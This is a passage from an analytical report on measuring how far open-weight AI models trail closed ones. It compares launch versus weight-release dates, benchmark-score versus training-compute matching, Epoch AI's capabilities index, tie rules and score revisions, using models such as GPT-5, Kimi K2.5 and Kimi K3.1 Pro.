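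Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported the launch of the earlier Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot again opened its service at once, and according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* it promised the weights by July 27. Raschka's chart, which counts to the day the weights came out, puts K3 95 days behind the closed frontier and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. Moving the end date to the launch shortens both lags:

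| Model | Launch | Weights | Lag to launch | Lag to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 (promised deadline) | 84 days | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | 52 days | 64 days |

The lag to launch is 84 days if Moonshot published K3's weights on the deadline it had set itself, and between 84 and 95 days if it published them earlier.

The choice between the launch date and the date the weights were released matters more as lags shrink. Twelve days is almost a fifth of K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag, but would hardly matter in a lag of two years.

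Another weakness of using the launch date as the end point for open-weight models is that the developer might never publish the weights. When K3.1 Pro launched on October 23, nobody could be certain that its weights would be released. A lag ending that day would have been provisional until the weights came out on November 4. An estimate that counts promised weights has to be corrected if the developer doesn't publish them.

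Evaluators can still use the time between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills while it was available only as a service. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the launch and four days before the deadline for the weights. Testing the service gave them a chance to warn people while Moonshot could still have held the weights back.

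### Which pair of dates suits which use?

For defenders, the lag should start when they can first use a closed model with the relevant skill, and end when attackers can use a comparable one without effective safeguards. The end date is usually the day the developer publishes the comparable model's weights. If the hosted version of that model already has weak safeguards, attackers don't need to wait for the weights, and the lag should end when the hosted version launches.

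The start date depends on which defenders the lag is meant to describe. Glasswing participants received Mythos Preview 211 days before K3.1 Pro's weights were published, while a company that had to wait for Fable 5 had 148 days. AISI measured the gap between release dates for its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months. That method suits a defender without early access, but it understates the time available to a partner who received the closed model sooner and started work immediately.

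A customer choosing a supplier cares about when a model becomes generally available. By Raschka's measure, a customer willing to use Moonshot's service waited 52 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that K3.1 Pro matched. A hospital that may not send its records to an outside company would have waited 64 days for the weights, plus the time to set up the machines.

If the lag is meant to show how much publishing a paper helps other developers, it should run from the paper's publication until another developer finishes training its model. A later end date would add the second developer's own publication delay, which has nothing to do with how useful the first paper was. Cottier's seven-month figure for Gopher measures this kind of lag, though DeepMind had a head start.

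A lag used to compare the skill of two developers or countries should run between the dates their models finished training, because release dates also depend on policy. A laboratory that tests its models for six months before release will appear to have a smaller lead than an equally advanced one that releases immediately.

### Can anyone check a private date?

One objection to using the date training ended is that outsiders have to guess it, whereas they can verify a release date. In the examples above, GPT-3's date of October 2019 is one researcher's best guess, and Mythos's date of mid-February is an assumption. A developer that wants to look further ahead can also say it had a model long before releasing it, and outsiders usually can't test the claim. If analysts could choose freely among private dates, they could produce almost any lag they liked.

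This is a good reason to base the main figure on public dates, but they aren't neutral. A lag between releases still includes the difference between the two developers' delays, even if nobody knows how large it is. Using public dates also means choosing which event to count. K3.1 Pro had two public dates, and Meta and DeepMind gave dates for different events on the same line of their model cards.

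Some private dates become public later. DeepMind gave Gopher's training dates in a paper published a year after training the model, and Zhang, Roller and colleagues released the logbook that Meta's engineers kept while training OPT-175B. When such records appear, researchers can revise an estimate based on release dates, as long as its author stated which dates they used.

When no records of the finishing dates appear, the lag can be bounded instead of guessed. Anthropic had a model at Mythos Preview's level by April 7, and no earlier than mid-February if Cloutier and colleagues' assumption is right. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained Kimi K3, so Moonshot presumably finished it after launching K3 on July 16, and certainly by October 23. On these assumptions, Moonshot's lag in finishing such a model was between 100 days (April 7 to July 16) and 250 days (mid-February to October 23).

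The lag from Mythos 5's release to K3.1 Pro's launch, 136 days, falls inside that range. The lag between the public dates may be roughly right, but it could also be almost four months too short or more than one month too long. An analyst who wants to compare the two companies' skill should report the whole range next to the 136 days. A defender can ignore the range, because preparation depends on when people outside the two companies could use the models.

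## Should models be matched on benchmark scores or on training compute?

A later model can count as matching the reference model if it performs as well, or if its developer used as much computing power to train it. For GPT-4, both rules give a lag of about 16 months. For GPT-5, the results are very different, because an open-weight model came within two points of GPT-5's score in less than six months, but none with a published estimate of its training compute has reached GPT-5's level.

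### How researchers estimate training compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. This gives the usual estimate for a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

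Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's paper reports the same figure.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, on each token. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 236 billion would make the estimate eleven times too high.

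Another method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying chip-hours by each chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the developer probably achieved. The two methods can give different estimates even for a well-documented model. For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI gets 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the formula and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the 6.4 million chip-hours that Meta reported, and uses the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴.

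Developers of closed models rarely publish any of these inputs, so analysts have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from reports that Mistral had spent less than €20 million on training. It assumed that chips rented for €1.90 per hour and ran at 30 percent of their top speed, which gave an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90 percent interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, so the top of the range is more than five times the bottom.

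Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates by how far off they might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. The estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is labeled "Speculative", so the true value could be anywhere from 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B

In November 2024 Epoch AI published a study that compared open and closed models on both benchmark scores and training compute. Ben Cottier, who had earlier traced the replications of GPT-3, led the research. According to TIME, the team analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and concluded that the best open model was about a year behind the best closed ones. The best-known example was Llama 3.1 405B, which matched GPT-4's capabilities when Meta released it in July 2024, about 16 months after the first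 version of GPT-4.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the study behind the one-year figure found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since Epoch AI's average for early 2026 is four months.

Matching on compute gives the same 16 months for GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B used almost twice GPT-4's estimated compute. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, an open-weight model released five weeks earlier, used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just short of GPT-4's estimate. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives Llama 3.1 405B an ECI of 128, compared with 126 for the first GPT-4.

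The agreement depends on GPT-4's compute being near the middle of its range:

| If GPT-4's training compute was | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (low end) | Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 | 15 months |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (best estimate) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (high end) | None with an estimate by June 2026 | More than 39 months |

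At the low end, the 15-month lag is slightly uncertain. If the hardware-based estimate for Llama 3 70B is right, that model reached the same level of compute in April 2024, after 13 months. At the high end, open-weight developers would still not have matched the compute of a model from 2023, although they passed its benchmark score long ago.

Even in 2024, a model did not always need GPT-4's compute to score well. In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-V2 answered 42 percent correctly and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 33 percent, each with an uncertainty of two to three points. DeepSeek-V2 used about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute and came out eleven weeks before Llama 3.1 405B. One test is weak evidence of overall ability, but someone who cared only about science questions would have found a match for GPT-4 sooner by comparing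 scores than by comparing compute.

### GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5

By 2026 the two measures differed much more than before. The figures below come from Epoch AI, except those for Llama 3.1 405B, which are given above. Grok 4 is a model from the American company xAI.

| Model | Kind | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128 |
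| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. That difference is well within the uncertainty of either score, so a lenient rule would count it as a match. A strict rule would not count a match until Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 and came out on April 20, 2026, 256 days after GPT-5.

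Moonshot trained K2.5 with about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute and little more than a quarter of GPT-4's. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by March 2023, so K2.5 is at least 34 months behind on compute, compared with less than six months on benchmark scores.

The 34-month lag applies to one model, not to open-weight developers in general. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's training compute 18 months before Moonshot released K2.5. But it used only 58 percent of GPT-5's estimated compute, so the compute lag behind GPT-5 has no end date yet.

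The strongest open-weight models since then have not needed as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of Llama's total. Epoch gives no estimate for Kimi K2.6 or for GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its training compute depends on how many of them are active and how many tokens it was trained on. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 110 trillion training tokens to match GPT-5's estimated training compute, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Without K3's active parameter and token counts, nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether an open-weight model has now caught up with GPT-5 on compute.

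Analysts should treat the tenfold ratio between GPT-5 and K2.5 as a rough estimate. Epoch AI labels K2.5's compute "Likely", so the true figure could be as high as 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while GPT-5's could be as low as 2.2 × 10²⁴. K2.5 could therefore have taken more compute than GPT-5, although that would require large errors in opposite directions and would be odd given how much more American developers spend on computing.

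### Why the two lags diverge

Better algorithms explain part of the difference, through the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Even if the leader now uses the same new algorithms, it trained the old model without them, so a follower can match that model with less compute.

A simple model shows how the two lags are related. Suppose that a model's score depends only on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that four numbers describe the situation:

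- R is how many times more compute the closed leader uses than the open-weight leader on the same date.
- G is the factor by which the closed leader's compute grows each year.
- A is the factor by which algorithms available to everyone improve each year.
- D is any extra efficiency that only the follower enjoys, for instance from distillation. With no such advantage, D = 1.

The closed leader had R times less compute ln R / ln G years ago, so this is the lag on compute. On scores, the follower's effective disadvantage is only R/D, and the closed leader's effective compute grows by G × A each year. So:

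lag on compute = ln R / ln G

lag on scores = ln(R/D) / ln(G × A)

With invented values of R = 10, G = 4, A = 3 and D = 1, the lag on compute is 20 months and the lag on scores is 11 months, even though the follower has no special advantage. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient (D = 3), the lag on scores falls to 6 months and the lag on compute stays at 20. Both lags are correct, and both can stay constant for years while the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in compute.

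Real models give a rough idea of A. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher with less than a sixth of the estimated compute, which implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4's score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. If GPT-4's compute was at the low end of its estimated range, the factor could be as small as 1.6. Both figures include any gains DeepSeek got from better data or from other companies' models, so they don't isolate the effect of better algorithms.

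If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 2.8 a year, they would have cut the compute needed for GPT-5's score by a factor of about 1.6 between the releases of GPT-5 and K2.5. The estimated difference in training compute between the two models is a factor of about eleven. If algorithms explained all of it, the compute needed for a given score would be falling more than a hundredfold a year. Something else must account for most of the difference: techniques that Moonshot had and OpenAI lacked, an advantage from distillation, OpenAI's choices in training GPT-5, or an error in the estimate.

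Distillation is a plausible contributor because it takes so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its small models on around 4 billion tokens of R1 solutions. By the formula, training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used for R1. The student's base model also took compute to train, but its developer would have trained it whether or not anyone later distilled R1 into it.

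The savings from distillation across a broad range of abilities are less clear. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The savings can be far larger for a narrow skill such as school mathematics, which is another reason a low compute figure is weak evidence that a model lacks a particular skill.

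Distillation also makes training compute harder to count. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash partly on the outputs of its larger model Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash's training therefore implicitly includes Pro's compute. If analysts always added the teacher model's compute, no student model could match its teacher on less compute, and much of the apparent efficiency would disappear. Adding it makes sense when measuring the total compute needed to produce a capability from scratch. Analysts should leave it out when measuring the compute a follower needs, because the follower didn't supply the teacher's compute.

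Compute estimates can also miss post-training. Epoch AI speculatively puts OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and R1 at 4 × 10²⁴. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in later stages. But those stages turned a conventional model into a reasoning model, so their compute matters most for the comparison. The omission may matter more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's data, progress in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The timing is consistent with later training stages now contributing much of the improvement, but doesn't prove it.

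Between May and December 2025, the ECI scores of DeepSeek's models rose while their estimated training compute barely changed. In Epoch AI's table, the May version of R1 has 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an ECI of 142.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December, has 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an ECI of 146.5. Matching on compute would treat the two models as almost identical.

Developers can also raise a model's score by using more compute when it runs. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so a 5,000-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as a 500-token answer. The longer answer may be more accurate, but R1's training compute is the same either way. Epoch AI likewise lists the same training compute for GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort.

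Many developers accept a lower score than their training compute could achieve. Epoch AI finds that the amount of training text per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times as much as DeepMind recommended in 2022 for getting the best performance from a given amount of training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a larger one trained with the same compute, but it performs less well. So two developers can use the same training compute and equally good algorithms but get different scores because one wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

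### Which question each measure answers

Defenders, customers and regulators can use a lag measured on benchmark scores to see when others can get a capability. Matching on compute could be dangerously reassuring to them, because it would have put K2.5 almost three years behind when the model scored within two points of GPT-5.

Access to a capability often depends on the hardware needed to run a model. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. Even so, someone with one such card can use a capability within about a year of its first appearance, without being able to train a comparable model.

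A lag measured on compute is a better guide to who has the resources to train large models. It could help a government judge whether export controls on chips are working, since a follower can do well on benchmarks for a while by using the leader's more efficient methods. It may also give early warning of a growing lag on scores. In the formula above, if the leader's compute advantage R grows and nothing else changes, the lag on scores eventually grows too.

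So far, the warning has not been very reliable. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the gap in training compute between open-weight and closed models had grown, while the capability lag had stayed roughly constant. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. Either open-weight developers have kept becoming more efficient, or the compute of a final training run is a poor measure of a developer's resources.

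There are good reasons to doubt training compute as a measure. Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much compute as K2.5 and scored slightly lower, so a developer can have enough chips for a large training run without using them well. Final-run compute also leaves out experiments. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute that AI laboratories pay for goes to experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A developer's total compute budget would be a better measure of its resources, but Epoch AI doesn't have enough data to track it.

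A more basic problem with compute lags is that compute estimates for closed models are becoming scarce. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, none of the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released after GPT-5 has a compute estimate. An analyst can still calculate how far open-weight models trail the newest closed models on benchmark scores, but not on compute.

For most purposes, the main lag should therefore be measured by matching models on benchmark scores. Where resources matter, it is safer to report the ratio of training compute with its range than to convert it to months. "About a tenth of GPT-5's compute, with a possible error of more than tenfold" makes the uncertainty clear, whereas "34 months behind" sounds precise and can mislead readers into thinking the follower needs 34 months to catch up.

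## How is a lag computed from scores, and how much does the rule matter?

An analyst who matches models on scores still needs a rule for converting those scores into a lag in months. One common procedure is to measure how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier on a single benchmark. Another is to combine many benchmarks into an index and compare the best closed and open-weight models on it. Small choices within either procedure can change the result a lot. Based on a single published table of scores, open-weight developers took anywhere from 100 to 403 days to match OpenAI's o3, depending on the start date and how close a score has to be to count as a match.

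### Crossing thresholds on one benchmark

The threshold method has four steps:

1. Choose a series of scores on a benchmark, for example every 5 percentage points.
2. For each threshold, find the release date of the first closed model to cross it.
3. Find the release date of the first open-weight model to cross it.
4. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. On several benchmarks, it was the first closed model to pass certain thresholds, and DeepSeek-R1, released on January 20, 2025, was the first open-weight model to pass them. The lag at each of those thresholds is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

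A lag measured this way is easy to interpret as the time until anyone could download a model that scores, say, at least 60 percent on a particular test. The gaps between thresholds also act as a crude tolerance for small score differences. Models that score 61 and 64 percent cross the same thresholds and count as equal, but a model that scores 59.9 misses the 60 percent threshold.

The main weakness is missing models, because few benchmarks cover every important release. If nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first, the recorded crossing belongs to a later model and the lag is too long. If the missing model is closed, the lag is too short. For each threshold, the analyst has to judge whether an untested model would probably have crossed earlier, and discard the threshold if so.

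Benchmarks also have a limited useful range. According to Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, bad and terrible models both score 0 percent, while good and excellent models both score 100 percent. A benchmark can only rank models that score in between, and models improve so quickly that they soon leave that range. Measuring the lag over several years therefore requires joining benchmarks together.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

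*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, describes how to "stitch" benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The equation resembles the one CAISI uses for single tasks, with an added slope for each benchmark:

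score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer fits all three to the known scores at once.

An invented example shows how this can compare two models that never took the same test. Model X took only an easy benchmark, model Y took only a hard one, and both scored 50 percent. Model Z took both benchmarks, scoring 73 percent on the easy one and 27 percent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Z's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty, because σ(1) = 0.73, and one unit below the hard benchmark's, because σ(−1) = 0.27. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder. A score of 50 percent means a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so Y is two units more capable than X.

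Epoch AI sets the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its *FAQ* says that absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but that a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The *FAQ* also says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If that relationship still holds, a model 8 points ahead has a time horizon about three times as long.

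A single score hides differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the statistical model to four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty. Open-weight models could match a closed model on a different date for each skill.

### One release, two lags

Even with the same scores, the two procedures can give different lags for the same model. In the table that Epoch AI published with its 2026 estimate, DeepSeek-R1 has an ECI of 139.9. The best open-weight model with a score before it was DeepSeek-V3, at 133.1. R1 therefore crossed every level in between on a single day, but closed models had first reached those levels at different times:

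| ECI level | First closed models to reach it | Lag when R1 came out |
|---|---|---|
| 134, 135 and 136 | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 12, 2024 | 130 days |
| 137, 138 and 139 | o1, December 17, 2024 | 34 days |

Averaging over the six thresholds gives 82 days. Comparing frontiers gives 34 days, because that procedure uses only the date when a closed model first reached R1's own score. The 82 days are the average time that the gaps R1 closed had been open, while the 34 days are how far behind R1 itself was. Raschka also uses each model's own score, but on a different index, and finds that R1 was 130 days behind.

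### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's four-month figure for early 2026 is the average of 148 daily gaps, one for each day from January 1 to May 28. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The gap is the number of days since that date.

Epoch AI used bootstrap resampling to define "significantly better". It drew many new sets of benchmark scores at random from the real set, with some scores repeated and others left out, and recalculated every model's ECI for each new set. If the open-weight model beat the former leader in at least 5 percent of the resampled sets, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up.

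Epoch AI compares the two models within each resampled set because much of the uncertainty affects both. If a set happens to contain many scores from one unusual benchmark, the estimates for both models may rise or fall together. Two models can therefore have wide, overlapping error ranges even though one ranks higher in almost every set.

The 5 percent rule is lenient, since an open-weight model that scores lower in 94 percent of the sets still counts as a match. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated ECI to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

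The published scores are enough to roughly reconstruct both figures. The table below uses a simple tolerance of 3 points instead of the bootstrap. Three models led the open-weight group during the period, and each gap starts on the day a closed model first beat the leading open-weight model's score by more than the tolerance.

| Best open-weight model | Period | Strict rule: gap starts | Average gap | 3-point tolerance: gap starts | Average gap |
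|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | January 1–26 | April 16, 2025 (o3) | 273 days | August 7, 2025 (GPT-5) | 160 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | January 27–April 19 | August 7, 2025 (GPT-5) | 214 days | November 18, 2025 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) | 111 days |
| Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | April 20–May 28 | November 18, 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 172 days | February 5, 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 93 days |

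Weighted by the length of each period, the average lag is 3.8 months with the tolerance and 7.0 months without it. The first figure is close to Epoch AI's, but the second is about a month higher than the six months Epoch AI reports, so the reconstruction isn't exact.

A strict rule often overstates the lag, because measurement error will put an open-weight model behind an equally good closed one about half the time, and the match is then missed until a better model comes out. Counting a statistical tie as a match can understate it, because an open-weight model with few test results has a very uncertain score and is harder to distinguish from the leader. Running more benchmarks could then lengthen the measured lag even if the models stayed the same. Reporting both figures, as Epoch AI does, at least shows how much the lag depends on the rule.

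Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the estimate leaves out models without enough public results to have an ECI. The omitted models can include the strongest ones that closed developers have chosen not to release.

### How eight points can equal four months

Epoch AI puts the score gap for the same 148 days at 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. This gap between closed and open-weight models corresponds to only four months, even though OpenAI released GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which are also about 8 points apart, 8.5 months from each other.

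Part of the explanation is that the frontier rises unevenly. In the 103 days after GPT-5 came out, the best ECI rose by only 0.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro then raised it by more than 3 points in a day. The 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 include that plateau, but the lag of an open-weight model that has passed GPT-5 need not. On April 23, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the slightly stronger GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model was almost 8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. K2.6 was above GPT-5 and below Gemini 3 Pro, so its strict time gap started with Gemini 3 Pro's release in November and was 156 days, or about five months.

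The rest comes from the tie rule. With a 3-point tolerance, K2.6 also ties with Gemini 3 Pro, and its time gap on the same day shrinks to 77 days. The score gap is a plain subtraction with no tolerance, so a small difference in scores can increase Epoch AI's score gap without increasing its time gap.

### Has the gap grown since 2025?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and summarised it as three months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The 2026 estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval for the lag, so the two estimates are only weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

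Epoch AI's 2025 and 2026 estimates both count statistical ties as matches. In the 2025 estimate, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although its ECI was 125 and GPT-4's was 126. But the 2025 estimate averages the lag over levels of capability, while the 2026 estimate averages it over days. If both frontiers rise steadily, the two averages are the same. When progress is uneven, averaging over levels gives more weight to large jumps in score, while averaging over days gives more weight to long waits between open-weight releases.

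The October estimate also left out recent open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, because Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score them. Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was.

### How long did it take to match o3?

The lag for one reference model is easier to check than an average. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. Its score in Epoch AI's 2026 table is 147.3. The first open-weight model in the table with at least that score is Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, but other models came close much earlier:

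| Matching rule | First open-weight model | Days from announcement | Days from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least o3's score | Kimi K2.5, January 27, 2026 | 403 | 286 |
| Within 1 point | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 1, 2025 | 346 | 229 |
| Within 2 points | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 25, 2025 | 217 | 100 |

Changing the start date moves every lag by 117 days. Allowing a 2-point shortfall moves the lag by 186 days, so in this case the matching rule matters more than the start date. Two points is small compared with Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o3, which runs from 144.2 to 154.3. In the table, Qwen3-235B Thinking was 1.5 points below o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 was 0.8 points below.

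The counts from December 2024 are less reliable than those from April 2025. OpenAI announced one version of o3 and released a different one, and the score in the table belongs to the released version. Counting from December therefore assumes that OpenAI already had a model as good as the one it later released.

The strict match may also have come earlier than January 2026, because some open-weight models in the table have no score. One is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 released on the same day. If it was at least as good as o3, the strict lag from o3's release was no more than 229 days. The 286 days are therefore the time to the first known match.

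### Looking backward and looking forward

Each completed lag connects two dates, and an analyst plotting a trend has to choose which date to plot it at. DeepSeek-R1 crossed o1-preview's thresholds after 4.3 months. In a backward-looking chart, that lag appears at January 2025, when the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 came out, and in a forward-looking chart it appears at September 2024, when the closed o1-preview came out.

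The time gap is a backward-looking lag. Defenders usually care more about the forward-looking one, but for recent closed models it is still unknown. These were the strict waits in Epoch AI's table as of May 28, 2026:

| Closed model | Release | First open-weight model with at least its score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 days |
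| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | None yet | More than 191 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None yet | More than 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | None yet | More than 35 days |

Leaving out the unfinished waits would bias a forward-looking trend. Suppose a third of closed models always take four months to match, a third take eight and a third take twelve. Among models released two years ago, every wait has ended and the average is eight months. Among those released ten months ago, only the four-month and eight-month waits have ended, so the average is six. Among those released six months ago, only the four-month waits have ended, so the average is four. A chart of completed waits would slope downward, and open-weight developers would seem to be speeding up although their pace had not changed.

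Backward-looking charts avoid this bias because they show only gaps that an open-weight model has already closed. An analyst who needs a forward-looking estimate can include the unfinished waits as lower bounds. Medical researchers do the same for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, using methods called survival analysis.

### Luck and changing scores

Any measured score includes some luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than most to have been lucky. This affects both the closed and open-weight frontiers, but unequally if evaluators test more closed models.

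Suppose five closed models and two open-weight models all have a true score of 150, and their measured scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be 152.3 among the closed models and 151.1 among the open-weight models, so the closed models will appear to be 1.2 points ahead although all seven are equally good. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the ECI rose by about a point a month, so at that pace luck alone would add more than a month to the lag. Testing each record-setting model again, and using only the new result, would remove most of this error.

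A model's ECI score can also change long after its release, whenever Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. Between the October 2025 table and the 2026 table, o3 rose from about 144 to 147.3, while GPT-5 stayed at 150 because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale. The gap between them fell from about 6 points to less than 3. Part of the change may have come from the older table listing separate scores for the medium and high reasoning settings, while the newer one gives each model a single score.

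A small revision to the scores can change a lag considerably. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 128.05 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 128.42. By a strict rule, Llama was at least 71 days behind, because GPT-4o was released 71 days earlier. In the 2026 table, Llama is ahead of GPT-4o, with 129.05 to 128.91, and the first closed model above it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only 33 days before Llama. Under Epoch AI's tie rule there is no lag, because Epoch AI rated Llama on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

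Analysts should therefore never mix scores from different versions of an index. An analyst who took o3's score of 144 from the older table and looked for a match in the newer one would pick Qwen3-235B Thinking, at 145.8, and get a strict lag of 100 days from o3's release instead of 286.

Other indexes have the same problem. The June 2026 calculation by yaroslavvb used version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is built around tests hard enough for current models. Early models score so low on it that their ranking is unreliable. The small model Solar Mini ranked above stronger open-weight models of its time, so yaroslavvb removed it by hand. By December, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index had reached version 5.0.1, with nine evaluations. Raschka therefore used a separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis fits with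 item response theory to make models released years apart comparable.

### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka's chart gives two lags for each leading open-weight model: one for the day its weights came out, and one for December 3, 2026.

| Open-weight model | Progress Index score | Weights released | Lag at release | Lag on December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | November 4 | 64 days | 93 days |
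| Amazon Ergo | 323 | December 1 | 175 days | 177 days |

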